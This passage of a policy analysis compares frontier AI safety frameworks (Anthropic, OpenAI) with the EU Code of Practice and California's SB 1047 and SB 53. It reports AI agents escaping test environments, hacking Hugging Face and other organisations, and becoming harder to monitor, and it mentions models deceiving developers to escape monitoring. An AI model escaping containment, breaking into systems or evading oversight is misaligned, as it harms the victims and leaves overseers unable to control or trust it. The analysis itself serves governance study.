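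Activating ASL-3 also made the definition of ASL-4 due under the 2023 timetable. Anthropic had by then described some capabilities that would require stronger protection, such as substantially helping a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. But Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.2 specified neither how secure an ASL-4 model had to be nor how well its safeguards had to resist misuse. In February 2026, nine months after the definition was due, Anthropic acknowledged that it had left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined".

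Anthropic's models were approaching the higher thresholds. On 10 February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, a capability that would have triggered further requirements. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

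Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

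The company has replaced its old commitments with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, which had not yet arisen when version 3.0 of the framework came out.

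Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

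Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act together, but the American government had moved towards promoting competitiveness instead. Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its own top standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written ASL-4 requirements that were easy to satisfy, but said this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

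Anthropic deserves some credit for not setting an easy ASL-4 standard, since few outsiders could have proved that it was too weak. But not all three reasons justify dropping the pause. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when tests were inconclusive, so uncertain tests did not stop an if-then rule from working. The lack of adequate safeguards is not an objection to the pledge either, because Anthropic had promised to pause in that situation.

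Acting alone remains a problem. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals continued, Anthropic would lose business and the world might be no safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already raised this concern in 2025, when it warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors used weaker safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues report the opposite worry, that standards will fall everywhere if each company measures its own risk against its competitors'. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework already allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and Meta also judge some risks relative to what other models can do. The Seoul commitments make no exception for competitors' actions, but they allow companies to revise their approach and explain why, which Anthropic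 did at length. Anthropic's revised framework is harder to reconcile with the pledge not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company can. Under earlier versions of the policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could have cited the policy as requiring training to stop. Now she has to persuade her managers that stopping is a good idea, much like the compliance officer in Black's study who has only a principle to cite.

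Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026. Not all the changes loosened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. It bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the company must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

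According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework described the security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical models. As a fallback, it included a commitment to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The missing detail became urgent in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

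OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its models, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI released it broadly as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

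OpenAI accepted real drawbacks. It restricted the model's most powerful cyber tools to a limited group and warned that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The two-week pause also shows that the commitment to halt had some practical effect, although OpenAI chose which training to stop and when to resume it.

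It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk. The National CIO Review reports that in tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have passed this test if the required rate were 90% and failed if it were 95%, but the framework had set neither requirement in advance.

Refusals are only one layer of protection, so a company could reasonably accept a lower refusal rate if it also monitors users and restricts dangerous tools. But OpenAI decided how much protection these layers together had to provide after it knew how much they could provide.

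| Question | Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | Anthropic since version 3.0 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| By when? | ASL-4 was due when Anthropic reached ASL-3 | Dates that Anthropic sets for itself | No date; safeguards are due when a model reaches a threshold |
| What applies in the meantime? | Existing safeguards and a pledge to pause | Anthropic's own plans; it may pause but need not | A commitment to halt development at Critical |
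| What force does the detail have? | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who checks? | Mainly Anthropic, with some outside reviews of procedure | Anthropic, with outside review of some Risk Reports | Mainly OpenAI, with some outside testing and security audits |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. He had not yet named the person who would oversee it when he signed it.

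These arrangements could fill a gap, because seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not mention internal audit. But controls and committees do not determine which capabilities are too dangerous to release, or how well a safeguard has to work. As with the EU's standard on quality management, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed its own procedures, but not that refusing 91.5% of prohibited requests was enough. Anthropic's earlier policy had the same limit, because it provided for outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

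### Whether anyone else could have written the detail

The companies' best defence for writing their own safety frameworks is that nobody else knew enough to do it. Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Anthropic points out that its models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, while by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. An official writing the ASL-4 standard in 2023 would have been guessing about models that did not yet exist.

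This explains why the frameworks have no jailbreak targets, but it does not explain everything they lack. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company taking the best provision for each criterion from any framework would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practice would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies can copy these arrangements. In analysing and evaluating risk, the combined best practice would score only 39%, perhaps because the methods do not exist yet.

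Some of these provisions may be easier to promise than to carry out. Companies outside the leading five wrote the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may face less pressure to act on what they write.

A company's superior knowledge is also a better reason to let it draft the detail than to let it amend the detail alone. A regulator that could not have written Anthropic's security standard might still have asked why the company was narrowing it in the month it took effect. A waiting period would require even less expertise from the regulator. If a weaker threshold could not apply to any model released within six months of the change, a company would gain little by weakening a threshold that a model was about to cross. It could still correct a badly chosen threshold, but the correction would only apply to models released after the six months.

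Without any such limit, how far a promise can be relied on depends on how hard it is to keep. Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3, which it had defined in advance and could meet at what it called a reasonable cost. It did not finish defining ASL-4, and it withdrew the pledge to pause when it expected the higher levels to be very hard to meet alone. One company's record cannot prove the general point, and Anthropic disclosed more about its reasons than most companies. But the pledge was meant for conflicts between safety and competition, and Anthropic had removed it by the time such a conflict looked likely.

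## The EU's duties for the most advanced AI models and the Code of Practice

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because the pledge was voluntary. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate the serious risks that their models create. Independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice that supplies much of the detail, but under the Code the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Article 55 duties since 2 August 2026.

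Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are among the most capable models that exist and whose dangers could spread at scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's final text with a statement from the experts, including Zacherl, who led the drafting of its safety chapter. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission acted. If many more companies then had to interpret the same duties, Kaplow's reasoning would favour more detailed rules.

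### Four duties with few fixed terms

RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out the duties. The middle column below lists the open-ended words in them.

| Duty | Open terms | What they leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Which tests to run, and how hard to try |
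| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "possible" risks; "mitigate" | How remote a risk a company may ignore, and how much risk may remain |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | "relevant information"; "without undue delay" | What to report, and within how many days |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | "adequate level" of cybersecurity | Which attackers the protection has to stop |

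"Mitigate" is the loosest of these terms. For high-risk systems, Article 9 at least requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 55 does not specify how far a risk must be reduced, so a company that reduced a very large risk by a tenth could say that it had mitigated it.

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) gives the Act's definition of a serious incident alongside the duties. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not list breaking into another company's computers, an omission that became important in 2026.

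### From a code to a standard

Codes of practice entered the Act late in the negotiations. The idea apparently goes back to November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for these models. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, which European standards could supplement later.

The final law keeps roughly that order. Until a harmonised standard exists, a company may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. Once a standard exists, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Under *Article 55*, a company that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

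If the first standard for the most advanced models covered only incident reporting, it is unclear from the Act whether companies could still rely on the Code for the other three duties, though it would be odd if they could not. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, does not raise this problem because it concerns high-risk systems.

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. If the Code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. This fallback was optional, like the one for the high-risk standards.

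The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties took effect. Companies had little time to adapt, but they were much better off than those waiting for the high-risk standards. The experts wrote the Code in only nine months. They consulted widely but did not need a consensus among national standards bodies. They also saved time by leaving the hardest question, the acceptable level of risk, to the companies.

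The Commission then had to assess whether the Code was adequate, and in August 2025 the Commission and a board of national representatives concluded that it was. This assessment matters legally, and the Commission says of another code, on labelling AI-generated content, that signing it without an assessment would not have "the same legal and supervisory value".

The original Act also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, on a Portuguese government website, lists this power. The amended Article 56 no longer contains it, but Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code. A favourable assessment presumably counts as approval.

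### What a company gains by signing

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, calls the Code non-binding. Signing creates no new legal duty, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory has less protection than a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, because the signatory has no presumption of compliance under the Act.

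Companies that use the code to prove compliance have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove it another way, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Suppose a model contributes to a death, and a signatory reports this after 12 days instead of the 10 that the Code allows. To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that 12 days was an "undue delay" under Article 55, because breaking the Code is not itself grounds for a fine. The Code's deadline would be useful evidence of undue delay, perhaps even against a company that had never signed. The FTC's non-binding guide had a similar role in Wyndham's case.

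By early August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and about 20 others had signed the Code of Practice, but no leading Chinese developer had. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation. More companies may have signed since.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also complained of "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

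Meta had a point about scope, because the Code requires companies to define who is responsible for managing risk at each level of the organisation and to estimate when their models will become more dangerous, and Article 55 mentions neither. But a company that refuses to sign still has the four duties. It has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate without an agreed list to point to, so refusing could leave it with more legal uncertainty.

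### Following a cyber risk through the Code

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, beginning with a written safety framework. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

The Code lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them much easier for criminals to carry out. A signatory has to assess this risk even if it built the model for office work.

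Next, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital network. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail. Testers have to match the skills of the attackers in the scenarios, so a company that imagines only amateurs can run easier tests than one that imagines a professional gang.

Under the Code, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to help. For most risks, the Code describes at least 20 working days as an appropriate time for testing. The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none.

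A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

After the tests, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had combined these two estimates, so the Code is an improvement. But the Code accepts an estimate in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

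The company then compares its results with risk tiers it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company has to justify the tiers and add a safety margin in case the tests miss something or the safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it determines the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

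Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 well-protected computer systems, and each model breaks into 30 of them (all figures are invented). The first company requires its strongest safeguards once a model breaks into 20 systems, and the second once a model breaks into 50. Both lower their threshold by 10 as a safety margin.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins in the test | 30 | 30 |
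| Tier for the strongest safeguards | 20 | 50 |
| Tier after the safety margin | 10 | 40 |
| Result | Strongest safeguards before release | Release with ordinary safeguards |

Both tiers are measurable, and both companies have followed the required steps. The AI Office could find the second company's justification unconvincing, but the Code contains no number for the Office to compare with 50.

The Code would have made it harder for Anthropic to leave ASL-4 undefined. A framework has to describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier, including tiers its models have not reached. But a "high-level description" is enough, and safeguards against misuse need only be "sufficiently robust" when people try to get around them. OpenAI could not have worked out from either phrase how many prohibited requests Astra had to refuse.

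The company explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see some of the evidence behind a score. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later.

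The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before the model is released, so it lacks the kind of advance check that the Pike River Royal Commission wanted for mines.

### Where the Code gives numbers

On security, the Code requires a company to defend at least against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. The defences must also cover insiders, which the Code says can include AI models. The company decides whether it should also expect attacks by foreign states.

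Some of the protective measures are precise enough for an inspector to check. The company should keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and review access rights at least every six months. It may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

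For incident reports, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

The days count from when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company with poor records might not realise for months that its model was responsible, so the Code also requires companies to track relevant information before any incident occurs.

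The Code is thus more precise about reporting and security than about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much as Schuett and colleagues expected.

### How "state of the art" updates the Code

The Code requires frameworks, tests and risk estimates to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. It prescribes few test methods that could go out of date. Suppose testers in 2025 normally give a model 10 attempts at each hacking task, and researchers show in 2027 that 100 attempts with better tools reveal twice as many successes (invented figures). A company that still allowed only 10 would probably fall short of the Code, even though nobody had amended it. The EU's reference documents on industrial pollution could take five years to reflect a similar discovery.

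The glossary defines "best practice" differently, as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, so even a weak test would qualify if they all accepted it as such.

Because the state of the art must go beyond best practice, companies cannot lower it just by agreeing among themselves. A university or government institute could raise it by publishing a better test. But outsiders need access to the models to develop such tests, and much of the research takes place inside the companies. A company that develops a better test also has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it could oblige the company to use it on every later model.

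Some measures, including the safety margin and the safeguards against misuse, need only be "appropriate". Under the glossary, a company can meet that requirement by following best practice, if this is enough to control the risk. The Code's introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, but "often" is open to interpretation.

The AI Office is the only body that can expect to see full frameworks and reports from all signatories. The public gets only summaries, and only when publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If one company tests its models much harder than the rest, the AI Office could describe the better method in guidance without identifying the company. Without such guidance, each company might believe that its own tests were at the forefront.

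The Code will also need revision. Zacherl and the other experts recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. Article 56 only requires the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, and sets no date.

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. Companies had a code for a year before officials had enforcement powers, whereas inspectors in New Zealand's mines had powers but no approved code. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into compliance.

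The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Corrective steps can include taking a model off the market. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Question | Company that signed the Code | Company that did not sign |
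|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | Experts appointed by the Commission; the company sets its own risk tiers | The company |
| By when? | Due in May 2025, published in July 2025 | No separate deadline |
| What applied in the meantime? | Article 55 from August 2025, without enforcement for a year | The same |
| What force does the detail have? | The company can rely on the Code, but following it is not conclusive | None; the company has to show that its own methods are adequate |
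| Who checks? | The AI Office, with reports from the company and outside evaluators | The AI Office |

### The incidents of 2026 as a first test

In mid-July 2026 an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the models generated more than 700 agents, which worked together to break in. At the end of the month Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

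Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That suggests the reporting duty had some effect even before the AI Office could enforce it. The officials did not say whether the companies met the Code's five-day deadline.

Whether the companies had a legal duty to report is less certain. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, and some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during tests, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the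 EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission's position makes sense as safety policy, since an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not the developer has started selling it, but it is harder to defend legally. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean trials that a developer deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, which helps the Commission's case if the company later releases the model in Europe, but less if the company only uses it internally.

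A second difficulty is that the Act's definition of a serious incident, unlike the Code's, does not list a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission might therefore have to show that the attack caused serious harm to property or disrupted critical infrastructure. As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to report incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. Their commitments are clearer than the Act on both points, but the Commission can impose fines only under the Act.

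On 29 August the AI Office used its new powers for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and a company can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

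According to ECO, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers to have external experts test very capable models. Article 55 does not mention external experts, and an explanatory passage in the Act refers to independent testing only "as appropriate". The firm requirement comes from the Code. If the Commission took Virkkunen's view in a case against Meta, it would be using the Code to interpret the duty of a company that had refused to sign it. The judges who advised on deep-sea mining did something similar when they read newer environmental rules into an older duty.

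On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a reporting duty, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company doesn't find out about it.

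A company can take every measure in the Code and still have an accident, just as a state can exercise due diligence and fail to prevent pollution, so the attack on Hugging Face does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke Article 55. But the Code requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, and recommends isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves out. It also requires a company to reassess its framework if an incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. Officials can therefore ask specific questions about what OpenAI did before and after the attack.

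As of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information, according to Uuk. Information requests come before any formal proceedings, though some reports had called this stage an investigation. Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations next.

### Checking what companies declare

In November, the campaign and research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called for full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

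A company reports how much computing power it used, which helps determine whether Article 55 applies. Under the Code, it also defines its risk tiers and decides whether it has stayed within them. If it understates the computing power or runs a weak test, the AI Office may have no obvious reason to look more closely.

Outside evaluators are a partial check. After release, a signatory has to give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 working days. But the signatory selects the evaluators, who cannot order it to change anything.

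The AI Office needs its own experts if it is to do more than read the reports. In July 2025 Zacherl and his colleagues called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, as at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The AI Office could begin by repeating the cyber tests in a single Model Report and comparing the scores, since the Code requires companies to make their tests reproducible and the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. If the scores matched, officials would know the company had measured the danger correctly. They would still have to decide whether the danger was acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for that.

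## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The legislatures of California and New York both voted for an open-ended duty to keep frontier models from causing a catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's version in 2024, and New York removed its version before it took effect. Those two states and Illinois now have laws that instead require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Like the EU's Code of Practice, these laws let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but they prescribe much less than the Code does about how to make that decision.

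### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly committee, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and assess its risks and add reasonable safeguards before release. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

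The final text required "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court judging this could have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similar models.

An early version of California's *SB 1047* would have had a new state office issue "guidance, standards, and best practices sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", according to a California Senate committee analysis. A later version would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the state's Government Operations Agency. The board would have had nine members, including people from industry, the open-source community and AI safety, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. The guidance on preventing risks would not have been mandatory. The agency's first regulations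 would have been due by January 2027, about two years after the bill became law, so developers would at first have had little to work from beyond the general duty.

Opponents said this was too uncertain. A group of Caltech researchers called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would cause catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees that nobody could give such a guarantee, because testers cannot discover everything a large model can do. But it points out that the bill did not require one. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", and stated explicitly that this did not mean practical certainty. Legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in the final amendments.

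Supporters answered that reasonable care is one of the most common duties in law, and that anyone who fails to take it may already be liable for the harm. This is true, but the duty is easier to apply to a surgeon than to an AI developer, because a court can ask other surgeons what they would have done. When the bill reached the governor, only four developers had published safety frameworks that a court could have compared.

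Vagueness was still a weak reason to reject SB 1047. Without the bill, developers remained subject to ordinary negligence law, which uses the same vague words and has no board to explain them. The veto mainly denied the state the power to act before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom relied less on vagueness than on the objection that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also wanted policy to rest on better evidence.

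### SB 53 and the promise to follow a framework

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as stepping back from regulating how developers operate and instead making them disclose what they do. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

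Such a company must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the official summary on CalMatters' website.

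That requirement is only to "describe", so a company could explain that it had read an international standard and adopted two of its clauses, and an official would have no minimum to hold it to. There are also few standards to incorporate for the most serious risks. "Industry-consensus best practices" don't fill this gap, because the companies that have to follow them largely determine what they are.

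SB 53 mentions "due care" only in the legislature's introductory findings, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. Findings explain why legislators passed a law but do not create an enforceable duty. California's attorney general can enforce the duties to publish a framework and follow it, to report incidents, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the top category. The same company could face a fine of €15 million under the EU's AI Act.

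Suppose that two companies have each developed a model that might help someone make a biological weapon (the companies and figures are invented).

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test its framework promises | A written quiz that takes an afternoon | A 20-day trial with outside biologists |
| Condition for release | The model scores below 95% | The full trial finds no serious danger |
| What it did | Ran the quiz, got a score of 90% and released the model | Found no danger in 12 days and released the model early |
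| Result under SB 53 | Complied | Broke the law |
| Likely result under a duty of reasonable care | Would struggle to defend its test if other developers did much more | Would have to justify leaving out eight days |

Company B knows far more about its model than Company A, but only Company B faces a penalty. Its easiest way to avoid another penalty is to promise ten days next time. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

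In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the duty that New York's legislature had passed, because a state could have used it against a company that failed to protect the public. The group also wanted agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it is a way of collecting evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues do not think the law should be final, and California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

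Publishing frameworks also helps in the meantime. Customers and journalists can see that Company A's test takes an afternoon, and an employee who knows that Company B cut its trial short has legal protection if she reports a serious danger. But California has no binding process for turning this evidence into minimum requirements. The Department of Technology recommends updates each year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), but legislators can ignore them, which makes this arrangement much weaker than the fallback rule in American air pollution law.

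### The first year of SB 53

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and that Wiener thought the state had made a mistake in settling for the narrower law. One reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, under which losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into another company's computers injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

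OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would have covered the July attack, but it would not have given the state any say in how dangerous a model may be at release.

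The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on losing control of its models, and the group said OpenAI had not published them for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation remains unproven, but SB 53 handles this kind of case well because an official can compare what a company promised to publish with what it published. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet.

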